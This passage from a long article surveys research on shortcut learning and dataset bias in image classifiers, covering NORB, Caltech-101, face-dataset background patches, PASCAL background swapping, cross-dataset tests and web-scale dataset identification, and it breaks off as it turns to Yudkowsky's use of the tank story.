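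In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, Bullinaria tested whether the training procedure was to blame by replacing it with random search. He repeatedly set the 25 weights and thresholds of a small network at random and kept the settings that got 15 of the 16 inputs right, whatever their output for the missing one. Finding 20 such settings took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 were wrong about the missing input. He then required each hidden unit to treat the four digits alike, which left 13 free parameters. Finding 20 networks now took 16.3 million attempts, and the symmetry guaranteed that all 20 were right about the missing input. He concluded that simple constraints are often enough, without the elaborate recoding that Clark and Thornton had in mind.

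The experiment demonstrates Mitchell's argument well because only the built-in assumption changed, but it is very small. Bullinaria acknowledged that the unconstrained network had more free parameters than training examples. Imposing the symmetry worked because parity treats all the digits alike, which he knew in advance.

Chater (1997), in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, objected that the two categories are not well defined. In his reading, even the identity function, which copies its input, belongs to neither. Parity is also an imperfect model of the tank problem. A learner that misses the tanks can still pass its held-out test by using the weather, but one that misses the parity rule has no other cue to use, so it fails at once on new cases.

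### Which cue will a network prefer?

None of this work predicts what a backpropagation network will do when two cues both fit its training set. Mitchell's argument implies that the network must have some inductive bias but doesn't identify it. The bounds apply to every rule in a class, so they don't predict which one training will reach. Pomerleau had to draw his network's weights to find out that it was using the grass.

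Later experiments on simplicity bias have filled part of the gap. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied on the digits and made practically no use of the photographs. When Shah and colleagues randomized the digits, performance fell to chance.

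In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Katherine Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and how "available" it was, meaning how easily a network could extract it. Linear models were relatively unbiased between the features, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make a network rely too heavily on the more available feature at the expense of the more accurate one. The learner in the table above relied on brightness because that produced fewer errors, but a network may rely on the weather even when outlines would have produced fewer errors on its training photographs.

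The researchers in these experiments built the features themselves, so they knew the candidates and could adjust how available each one was. The roadside grass in Pomerleau's images was presumably a very available cue, but researchers still have no agreed scale for comparing the availability of grass and a painted line in ordinary photographs before training.

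## Image benchmarks that could be solved without recognizing the object

Dataset builders who can't predict which cue a network will use can try to collect images in which only the intended feature predicts the label. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) tried this with NORB, a dataset of toy images, in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. They wanted to test whether a classifier could recognize objects purely by shape, using a benchmark in which "no hidden regularity can be used". Most researchers were instead competing on collections of ordinary photographs, and a few groups re-examined those collections to find out what a high score measured.

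### Fifty green toys

LeCun and colleagues photographed ten toys from each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They put each toy on a turntable in front of a pair of cameras and recorded it from 36 directions and 9 heights, under 6 combinations of lights. Every toy appeared under all six, so a network could not use the lighting to tell the categories apart, the way the network in the tank story supposedly did.

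They also painted all the toys the same bright green and converted the pictures to grey, which eliminated colour and surface texture as cues. Most of the aeroplanes were bigger than most of the human figures, so they rescaled the toys to a standard size. Then they cut out each toy with its shadow and pasted it onto a new background. For the harder versions of the dataset, they picked the backgrounds at random and made small random changes to each toy's position, size, tilt, brightness and contrast.

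A convolutional network was trained on five toys from each category and tested on the other five, so it had to recognize toys that were not in its training set.

| Test images | Network's error rate |
|---|---|
| Centred toys on plain backgrounds | 6.6–6.8% |
| Plain backgrounds, small random changes | 7.1% |
| Textured backgrounds, small random changes | 10.6% |
| Cluttered backgrounds, two cameras | 16.7% |
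| Cluttered backgrounds, one camera | 39.9% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 80% on the plain backgrounds and 83% on the others, which had a sixth category for images without a central toy. The cluttered images also had a second toy near the edge, which sometimes hid part of the main one. On these, the two-camera network correctly identified 96% of the images without a central toy but only 69% of the cars, and mistook a fifth of the cars for trucks.

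The gap between the one-camera and two-camera results suggests that the network used the small differences between the two views, which reveal depth, to find the toy's outline. Depth is a good cue, but the 16.7% figure would have badly misled anyone building a single-camera system.

Support vector machines had error rates of about 13% on the centred toys. When LeCun and colleagues trained them on centred toys and tested them on toys with small random changes, the error rate rose to 34% for one version and 48% for another. The changes moved a toy by at most three pixels and tilted it by at most five degrees. The classifiers had no colour or background to exploit, so they must have learned something about shape, but what they learned worked only when the toys were in the standard position. The distribution shift therefore raised the error rate without a spurious correlation.

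NORB still had some regularities. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that the six lightings were identical in training and testing, which made the plain version unrealistically easy. The tens of thousands of test images also showed only 25 toys, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a convolutional network could learn shape when nothing else predicted the label, and that some neural network researchers were designing against unintended cues well before 2012. It doesn't show what the same network would have learned if another cue, such as color, had also predicted the label.

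### What an average photograph looks like

Caltech-101 was the standard test for recognizing many kinds of object. It contains pictures from 101 categories, such as aeroplanes, faces and flamingos, with about 50 images in most categories. Fei-Fei Li, Marco Andreetto and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato collected the images in September 2003 (*Caltech 101*, Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022).

For *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006), co-author Antonio Torralba resized all the images in each category of the benchmark to the same dimensions and averaged them pixel by pixel. A person could still recognize many of the categories from the averages, which would have been nearly uniform blurs if the objects had varied widely in position and pose. Ponce and colleagues concluded that the objects tended to be centred and in a stereotyped pose, with little or no clutter around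 them. The same procedure on a newer collection, the 2006 images of the PASCAL recognition challenge, produced averages in which the categories were barely visible.

Averaging the images in each class takes very little work, and it would have immediately exposed the problem in the tank story, because one average would have been darker than the other. It is much less useful for finding cues whose position varies from image to image, such as a patch of snow behind a wolf.

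Ponce and colleagues also doubted that rising scores meant better recognition. Nearest-neighbour classification of grey images, a crude baseline, got 16% of Caltech-101 right, and the first method in their comparison, from 2004, got 17%. By 2006 the best methods reached about 60%, but the top three represented objects in completely different ways, so the scores did little to show which representation was right. The images had also been public long enough for researchers to tune their programs to them.

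### A model with no tolerance for movement

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested Caltech-101 with a model they expected to fail, a rough imitation of V1, the first area of the visual cortex to process what the eyes see. The model applied 96 filters, one for each combination of 16 orientations and 6 stripe widths, at every point of a greyscale image. A linear support vector machine then learned to assign categories from the filters' outputs. The model had no mechanism for treating a car on the left of a picture and a car on the right as the same kind of thing. Neuroscientists regard such a model as a baseline that any serious theory of recognition should beat.

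With 15 training images per category, the model classified 61% of the test images correctly, and with 30 it classified 67% correctly. Chance was below 1%, and the same kind of classifier working directly on pixels scored 16% and 17%. The model matched or beat five leading recognition systems. Pinto and colleagues checked that no image was in both the training and test sets, because an earlier version of Caltech-101 had contained duplicates. They also scrambled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance, as expected.

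They then built a test that looks much easier, with only two categories, cars and planes. They rendered the objects from three-dimensional computer models on backgrounds unrelated to the category, which let them control how much the objects varied in position, size and angle. As they increased the variation, the model's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two categories. More training data hardly helped; at one level of variation, using 1,530 training images per category instead of 100 raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

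There are two possible reasons for the high score on Caltech-101, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Pinto and colleagues noted that the backgrounds were strongly related to the categories, so the model may have recognized some objects by their surroundings. But the photographers had also framed their subjects, so the model could have matched a plane's outline because it was always in about the same place. An outline is hardly an unintended cue, and a model that relied on it would have recognized the object, though only in the standard view, like the support vector machines on the centred toys. Neither the surroundings nor a standard outline would have been enough in the test with cars and planes.

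Slides by LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, report that convolutional networks held the record on NORB, but that one trained only on labelled images scored 20% on Caltech-101 with 30 images per category, barely better than raw pixels. LeCun blamed the small number of labelled images, which is plausible for a network with many weights. Still, choosing by Caltech-101 scores would have favoured a model that failed when objects moved over a type of network that had handled new views of unfamiliar toys.

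The 2008 paper did not test the leading systems on cars and planes, so they might have reached their Caltech-101 scores in a better way than the V1 model did. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues checked this in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks* (2011). They rebuilt or obtained five leading methods, confirmed that each matched its published score on Caltech-101, and tested them on cars and planes placed at random on more than 2,000 natural scenes. The five had similar scores on Caltech-101 but very different scores on this test. Several did worse than the V1 model, and some did worse than raw pixels. Only one, loosely based on the visual system, was clearly better than the V1 model.

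The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same when Pinto and colleagues changed the objects, tripled the number of training images or used four categories instead of two, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. *Human versus machine* (Pinto, Majaj and colleagues, 2010) reported that the leading methods of the time also performed far worse than people on similar tests. But *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that deep networks compared favourably with a much later stage of the visual system.

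Pinto's group later used the V1 model as a routine check. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms* (2009) treats the model's score as a lower bound on the amount of "trivial regularity" in a test set. According to the same paper, the model had also matched or beaten purpose-built systems on several standard face datasets.

### Recognizing people from a blank wall

A program could solve some face recognition benchmarks using parts of the image that showed no face. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools*, Shamir (2008) cut a small patch from the corner of every picture in several well-known face datasets, where no face or hair was visible, and trained a program to identify the person from the patch alone.

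The program calculated 2,633 numbers describing features of each patch, such as its texture, contrast and edges. It gave more weight to the numbers that best separated the people in the training set, then used nearest-neighbour classification to assign each test patch to a person. For most datasets, Shamir trained it on 80% of each person's pictures, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

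| Dataset | People | Chance | Accuracy without the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Two of the high scores have clear explanations. Most of the ORL patches included a bit of clothing, and each person in the Essex dataset was deliberately given a different background for work on separating faces from their surroundings. The scores on the JAFFE and Indian patches are harder to explain because those patches looked blank. Objects were visible behind the faces in Yale B, but the background seemed to be the same for everyone. Even the 13.5% score on FERET is more than 130 times the chance rate.

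Shamir attributed the results to the way the pictures were taken. If a photographer takes all of one person's pictures in a single session, small differences in lighting, focus or camera position can identify the session, and therefore the person. As with the tank photographs, randomly splitting the pictures into training and test sets can't reveal the problem. Shamir suggested taking each picture of a person on a different day.

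The experiment shows that the cue was available, but not that any published face recognition system used it. Some systems used only the face itself. Shamir thought their scores might be inflated too. This is possible because the same lighting affects both the wall and the face, but his patches could not test it.

He also proposed a correction. If a system recognizes a fraction *C* of the faces and a program recognizes a fraction *B* of the blank patches among *N* people, the system's real accuracy would be

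*P* = *C* − (*B* − 1/*N*).

For a system that scores 98% on JAFFE, this gives 0.98 − (0.94 − 0.10) = 14%. That is much too low if the system looks at faces, because the formula treats every picture that a program could identify from the background as if it had been identified that way. A high *B* is a good reason to distrust a score, but replacing the backgrounds and running the system again would better show how much of the score depends on the faces.

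### Shuffling the backgrounds

Zhang, Marszalek and colleagues (2005), in *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, did something very similar with everyday objects. They used the 2005 PASCAL challenge, in which programs had to decide whether a photograph contained a bicycle, a car, a motorbike or a person. Ponce and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, summarized the results the following year. They were suspicious because teams had done quite well at deciding whether a photograph contained an object but poorly at locating it.

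The challenge had two sets of test images, one from the same sources as the training images and the other from new sources, such as Google's image search and local photographs. The figures below are the accuracy of Zhang's classifier at the threshold where it misses objects as often as it raises false alarms. Guessing would score 50%.

| Object | Images from the same sources | Images from new sources |
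|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 90.3% | 68.1% |
| Cars | 93.0% | 74.1% |
| Motorbikes | 96.2% | 79.7% |
| People | 91.6% | 75.3% |

The classifier was a support vector machine that compared images by their small distinctive patches, ignoring where in the image each patch was. People had marked the objects in every photograph, so Zhang and colleagues could separate object patches from background patches. They first trained and tested the classifier on backgrounds alone. The background was often enough to identify the category when the test images came from the same sources as the training set. It was much less useful for images from new sources, where the classifier did hardly better than chance on bicycles.

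That explains part of the drop in the table, but probably not all of it. The new images also varied more in the size and pose of the objects and in how much of each object was hidden.

A classifier may not rely on the background even when the background predicts the label, so Zhang and colleagues also swapped backgrounds between photographs, for example by putting a person against the background from a photograph of a car. A classifier trained on the original photographs did much worse on these. But when every test photograph had a background from the same natural scene, the classifier usually did about as well as on the originals, or better. If it had depended on seeing the right background, the fixed scene should have hurt it too. Backgrounds seem to have done harm mostly when they were cluttered or typical of some other object.

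The fixed scene did hurt performance on motorbikes from the familiar sources. Of those 216 test images, 172 came from an older Caltech collection and had very little clutter, so any added background made them harder.

A classifier trained on photographs with shuffled backgrounds could not rely on the background, yet it did about as well on the original photographs as one trained on the originals. Training on objects with the backgrounds removed worked less well, probably because the classifier had not been trained on clutter. Pomerleau had found much the same with his driving network when he disturbed the roadside in its training images.

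### When the background is a fair cue

Using the background to recognize an object can be legitimate. Cars are more common in streets than in living rooms, so a street is useful evidence when the car itself is small or half hidden. Ponce and colleagues accepted this, and thought background correlations might well help methods designed to use context, for instance by suggesting where in a picture to look. They also saw the risk that a program trained on cars in streets would fail on a car in a field. A Darmstadt team in the PASCAL challenge avoided this risk by training only on the objects, but gave up any help from context.

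In Zhang's experiments, the classifier did best when both training and test images contained only the object. But this result came from one method that mixed object and background patches together, and it relied on outlines drawn by people, whereas a classifier in ordinary use has to find the object by itself.

Whether it is reasonable to use context depends on the task. Someone sorting photographs from a single party can reasonably identify people by their clothes, as Shamir's program presumably did on ORL. A lock that opens for its owner's face should not rely on clothes or background, because a thief can stand in front of the same wall.

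For less obvious cases, the builder can compare a classifier that uses the background with one that doesn't, on photographs from the intended use. Suppose the classifier that looks only at the object is right 85% of the time in any setting. The one that also uses the background is right 93% of the time in usual settings and 60% in unusual ones. If a fraction *u* of the photographs have unusual settings, using the background is more accurate overall when

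0.93(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u* > 0.85,

which means when *u* is below about 24%. With 5% unusual settings, it wins by 91% to 85%. For a photo library that probably settles the matter. For a vehicle that must notice a person lying on a motorway, the 60% matters far more than the average.

The builder therefore needs separate scores for usual and unusual settings, and photographs of unusual settings take some effort to collect. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain only about 50, so the 60% score on them would be uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points either way. The builder can make as many as needed by swapping backgrounds, but a motorbike in front of a kitchen may never occur in practice. A low score on such images shows that the classifier is sensitive to the background, but not that it will fail at its job.

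Most researchers had no particular application in mind and no photographs from one. Torralba and Efros (2011) instead used researchers' existing datasets to measure how well classifiers trained on one dataset worked on the others.

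## Training on one image collection and testing on another

In a cross-dataset test, a classifier may score lower on the second collection because it relied on cues specific to the first, or because the second is harder. To separate these causes, researchers also need to know how well a classifier trained on the second collection scores on that collection.

In the 2005 PASCAL challenge, Zhang and colleagues' classifier made more than three times as many errors on the second set of test images, which came from new sources, as on the first. The challenge had no training images from those sources, so nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the images being unfamiliar and how much from their being harder to classify.

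PASCAL continued every year, and in 2010 Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues noted in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that it had become the accepted benchmark for object detection. Tests across collections remained rare. In 2011, Torralba and Efros complained in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that virtually no papers trained on one major dataset and tested on another.

### Guessing which dataset a photograph came from

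Torralba and Efros first took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. If all 12 datasets had been random samples from the same population of images, no classifier could have done better than guessing.

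Some of this is unsurprising, since one dataset showed household objects on a black background and others specialized in whole scenes or single objects. The classifier tended to confuse datasets of the same type, such as Caltech-101 and its successor Caltech-256. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment with cars cropped from images in five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

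Members of Torralba and Efros's laboratories also played the game, and most got more than 75% right, although they had the easier task of matching each dataset to three of its most recognizable images. At the conference where they presented the paper, Torralba and Efros offered a dinner to the best player. Lana Lazebnik, who had worked with Ponce on the earlier critique of Caltech-101, won with a perfect score.

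The game showed that the datasets differed, but not whether the differences hurt a car classifier's performance. Torralba and Efros ran a second experiment to find out.

### Cars at home and away

They chose six datasets in which people had labelled cars. SUN09 and LabelMe consist mainly of whole scenes. The other four are PASCAL 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC, a small collection that researchers had put together themselves. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 500 photographs with cars and 2,000 without. They then tested it on all six datasets, using 50 photographs with cars and 1,000 without, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

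Their measure was average precision. The classifier sorts the test photographs from most to least likely to contain a car. At each photograph that really has a car, the researcher works out the precision, meaning the share of photographs up to that point that have cars. The average of these values is the score. If there are three cars, in first, third and sixth place, the average precision is

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72,

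or 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. A perfect ordering scores 100. With 50 cars among 1,050 photographs, a random ordering would score about 5.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
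| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

The columns are the test sets. Scores average 53.4 on the diagonal, where training and test images come from the same dataset, and 27.5 elsewhere.

The fair comparison is down a column of the table, between classifiers tested on the same collection, because some collections are harder than others. The ImageNet classifier falls from 57.4 on ImageNet to 36.0 on PASCAL, but PASCAL's own classifier scores only 35.2 there, so the drop reflects PASCAL's difficulty rather than a disadvantage of training on ImageNet. The PASCAL classifier scores higher on ImageNet (43.9) than on PASCAL, but still well below the 57.4 that ImageNet's own classifier reaches.

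Test difficulty also distorts some of the percentages that Torralba and Efros calculated for each row. In the experiment with people instead of cars, they listed ImageNet's "drop" as −63%, meaning that its classifier scored higher on average on the other datasets than on ImageNet. That average was high only because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy. On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, the ImageNet classifier scored about half as much as the classifiers trained on those datasets.

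The overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5 doesn't have this problem, because every test set counts equally in both averages. Caltech-101 and MSRC contribute a lot to the fall, but the average still drops from 38.7 to 22.6 among the other four datasets.

The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on its own test but averaged 26.7 on the other datasets. Much of that drop was because its own test was easy, but it scored only 19.5 on PASCAL, far below the classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet. The difference was clearer in detection, where the program must also find the car within the photograph. On SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL and MSRC, car detectors trained on the same dataset they were tested on averaged 68, while the detector trained on ImageNet averaged 48 and the one trained on Caltech-101 averaged 20. Torralba and Efros thought researchers should have retired Caltech-101 long before.

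These classifiers were all support vector machines trained on hand-designed image features, not neural networks. The experiment shows that researchers' image collections differed enough to reduce a standard learning algorithm's accuracy, but a network trained on the same images might have lost more or less accuracy. Torralba and Efros also doubted that a better algorithm could solve the whole problem. If a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, even a good algorithm would have no basis for classifying a family saloon seen from the side as a car.

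### Where the bias comes from

Torralba and Efros suggested four causes. Selection bias comes from which pictures people collect, such as street scenes, landscapes, or search results for a keyword. Capture bias comes from how photographers take them, usually with the object in the middle. Almost all the mugs in Google's image search, for example, had the handle on the right. Label bias arises when people define categories differently, so that one person labels as "grass" what another labels as "lawn". Negative-set bias concerns the pictures without the object, from which the classifier learns what the rest of the world looks like.

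Torralba and Efros tested the effect of negative examples separately, because they thought it got the least attention. They kept each car detector and the cars in its test the same, but replaced the examples without cars, which had come from the detector's own dataset, with a mixture from all six datasets. The detectors from SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL lost between 16% and 20% of their average precision, so they were mistaking unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet's detector improved from 60.5 to 65.2, probably because its own negative examples were already varied and difficult. Caltech-101's score did not change and MSRC's fell only slightly, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the cars in those datasets being too easy to find.

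Only the negative examples changed, so the result is good evidence that the choice of negatives mattered. Torralba and Efros gave the example of boats, which nearly always appear on water. To train a classifier to detect the boat rather than the water, a dataset needs many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. They did not test how many would be enough, because that would have required a huge number of labelled photographs.

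"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) estimates how much a training example from one dataset is worth when testing on another. If training on *n* cars from PASCAL produces a certain score on PASCAL's test, and matching that score takes *n*/α cars from LabelMe, then each LabelMe car is worth α PASCAL cars. Here α was 0.26, so replacing 1,000 PASCAL cars would take about 3,850 from LabelMe. The value was below 1 for every pair of different datasets, although nothing in theory requires this. The paper judges existing datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" as training data for programs meant for real-world use.

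### Subtracting each dataset's bias

Pooling several datasets to reduce bias can make a classifier worse. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues trained car classifiers on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. Classifiers trained and tested on a single dataset had an average precision of 0.743. One trained on all four together averaged 0.699 on the same tests, despite having far more examples.

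The team, which again included Torralba and Efros, tried to separate what the datasets had in common from what was peculiar to each. A linear support vector machine has one weight for each image feature. Khosla and colleagues wrote the weights for dataset *i* as

*w*ᵢ = *w* + Δᵢ,

where *w* is the same for all datasets and Δᵢ is the bias of one. Training penalizes the errors that *w* makes on images from every dataset, the errors that *w*ᵢ makes on images from its own dataset, and the size of the weights. If the penalty on the size of Δᵢ is very large, the biases shrink to zero and the result is an ordinary pooled classifier. With a moderate penalty, a feature that indicates cars only in Caltech-101 can get a large weight in Caltech-101's Δ and a small one in *w*.

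The common weights were tested by training on three of the datasets and testing on the fourth, for five kinds of object. They beat an ordinary pooled classifier by 2.8% on average. The bias weights also seemed to capture what was particular to each dataset, as intended. Given pictures of people from all four datasets, Caltech-101's bias weights picked out Caltech-101's pictures with an average precision of 0.954, although they had not been trained to do this.

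The gain is small but fairly consistent. However, the method can detect a bias only if the training datasets differ in it. If photographers everywhere put cars in the middle of the picture, the common weights will include a preference for the middle.

### The same tests with features from a deep network

By 2015 researchers could replace hand-designed features with ones that a deep network had learned. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) used a network already trained on ImageNet, of the type that had won the 2012 contest. They described each image by the activity of 4,096 of the network's hidden units and trained support vector machines on these features. The learned features made 12 datasets easier to tell apart than before.

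The effect on recognition depended on the object. The ETH80 dataset consists of toys and models photographed in a laboratory. A car classifier trained on ETH80 scored 90.9 in average precision on real cars from another dataset, MSRCORID, while one using hand-designed features scored about 25. But a cow classifier trained on ETH80 scored 90.1 on ETH80 itself and only 5.3 on MSRCORID. Tommasi and colleagues suggested that cows are harder because they vary more and are not rigid.

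Part of the loss on cows came from the negative examples. The cow classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 14.1 on PASCAL. When Tommasi and colleagues tested it on PASCAL's cows and MSRCORID's pictures without cows, it scored 69.4. The classifier could recognize the unfamiliar cows well enough but confused them with other things in PASCAL's pictures. Each test used only 18 pictures of cows, so the scores are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

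Whether deep features reduced dataset bias depends on how one measures it. In a test with 40 categories, a classifier trained on Caltech-256 with hand-designed features was right 25% of the time on Caltech-256 and 12% on two other datasets. With deep features, it was right 73% of the time on Caltech-256 and 38% on the others. The relative drop in accuracy became slightly smaller, but the gap grew from 13 percentage points to 35. Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on the gap and concluded that the bias had become more significant. Even so, deep features made the classifier much more useful on other datasets.

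With deep features, Khosla's method mostly stopped helping and usually did worse than simply pooling the datasets. A cruder approach worked better. The classifier labelled images from the new dataset, added the ones it was most confident about to its training set, and repeated this ten times. This can fail if the early labels are wrong, but with deep features they were accurate enough for the scores to keep improving.

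### Web-scale collections are still easy to tell apart

Later collections were thousands of times larger, and their builders hoped they would be less biased. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test of naming an image's source collection with three of them: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each. It identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could look through the labelled training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

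This figure isn't comparable with the 39% from 2011, because that test had 12 datasets to choose from and only 1,000 training images for each. The new network scored only 43.2% when trained on 10,000 images per dataset with no artificial variations of them. When trained on the full million, even a small version with 7,000 weights, not many more than Pomerleau's driving network had, reached 72.4%.

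Liu and He checked that the network wasn't just memorizing. They divided YFCC at random into three pretend datasets and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorize the training images if there weren't too many, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

They also tested whether these differences affected what a network learns. The datasets had no common labels, so they trained networks to recognize which two altered pictures came from the same original, and measured the penalty for wrong answers on each dataset. On every dataset, the network trained on it had the lowest penalty, but by widely varying margins. On LAION, which was drawn from the same web archive as DataComp, the LAION network's penalty was 1.779, the DataComp network's was 1.801 and the YFCC network's was 2.764. A network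 trained on a mixture of six datasets, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average penalty. Pooling helped here, unlike in Khosla's test with cars, though a lower penalty on this artificial task may not mean better recognition of objects.

### Content or resolution?

The network may have relied on what the pictures show or on something trivial about the files to identify which dataset an image came from. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new network on what was left, in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*.

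| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of which object is where | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description in words | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Even the average colour helped, mainly because YFCC's pictures were much darker than the others. A classifier that measured brightness, like the one in the tank story, would have had some success on these modern collections.

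Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argued that the networks mostly relied on resolution. The three collections differ in typical image size, and resizing images to a standard size leaves slight traces. To test this, they gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. Of 1,000 textures that started at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each of the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the textures started at 640 by 640, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking all the real images to a very small size before enlarging them reduced accuracy from about 85% to 70%.

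The textures had no content, so they are strong evidence that the networks used resolution. The evidence is weaker for Saleknia and Sabokrou's further claim that the datasets barely differ in content. They had a program sort the images into three groups by content, without the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. But the program groups images by their most prominent differences, which need not be the differences between the datasets. A classifier identified the dataset 63.8% of the time from Zeng's one-sentence descriptions, which resolution can hardly explain because the descriptions contain no pixels.

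Both kinds of difference therefore exist, and either is enough for a network to identify which dataset an image came from much more accurately than by guessing. But a trace of resizing may be harmless to someone who wants to recognize cars, so a network's accuracy at identifying a dataset is a poor guide to how much trouble the dataset will cause.

### When the dataset predicts the answer

The problem is likely to be worst when the dataset an image comes from helps to predict its label. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this in networks that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Such networks learn from many small datasets from different laboratories, each with its own room, camera positions and tasks. In a simulation, three of these networks were told to put a spoon on a towel but went to pick up a Coke can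 instead, a task from a different part of their training data.

Xing and colleagues worked out how strong the link between camera position and task becomes in a simplified case. Suppose two datasets have no positions and no tasks in common, and within each dataset position and task are independent. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (either one determines the other), the strength of the link is

4 / (*C* + 4),

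where *C* measures the variety within the datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the positions and one for the tasks in each dataset, and the entropy of *k* equally common options is log₂ *k*. With one position and one task per dataset, *C* is 0 and the link is perfect. With four of each, every entropy is 2, *C* is 8, and the strength falls to a third.

Adding variety to the training data helps only if it doesn't create new correlations. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. The network's success rate on new combinations of position and task dropped to zero.

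They also trained a real robot arm with two cameras, using one task filmed only by the first camera and another filmed only by the second. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task it had seen from that camera instead of the one it was told to do. After they added a third task filmed by both cameras, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the robot stopped choosing tasks by camera. The third task also added training data, which could explain some of the improvement. But adding computer-generated views of the original two tasks from the other camera, with no new demonstrations, raised success to 55%, so breaking the link between camera and task probably accounts for much of it.

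A network can also lose accuracy on a new dataset for reasons largely unrelated to recognizing where its data came from. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, studied 17 public collections of brain scans. They compared eight methods, most of them neural networks, for turning a scan into a list of numbers, and trained linear classifiers on the numbers to identify the type of scan, meaning the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Within a single dataset, the classifiers were right 84–97% of the time. When trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, they were right 44–72% of the time.

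All eight methods also made it possible to identify the dataset with 84–95% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing. But 3DINO, the network that identified datasets best, also did best on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov tried four standard techniques for removing information about the dataset. None of the 32 combinations of technique and method significantly improved the recognition of scan types in a new dataset, and seven significantly worsened it.

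Their explanation treats each scan as a point in space, so going from one type of scan to another means moving in some direction. A linear classifier learns a direction that suits its training datasets, and it fails on a new dataset where the same two types differ along another direction. The classifiers did better on a new dataset the more closely its directions matched those of the other datasets. Removing the information that identifies a dataset doesn't make the directions match, and it also removes some of the information about scan type. These results cover only linear classifiers on fixed features, so retraining the whole network might give different results.

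Correcting for the dataset did help with another task, recognizing a patient's sex. One method used simple image statistics instead of a network. Adjusting these statistics to have the same average and spread in every dataset raised its accuracy on new datasets from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 65%. Part of the problem was that each dataset's values had shifted as a group, which this adjustment can undo.

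## How AI risk writers used the tank story

Most people who retold the tank story wanted to warn students about careless data collection. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it as part of an argument that a machine far more intelligent than people could do enormous harm because of what it had learned to value.

### A machine rewarded by smiles

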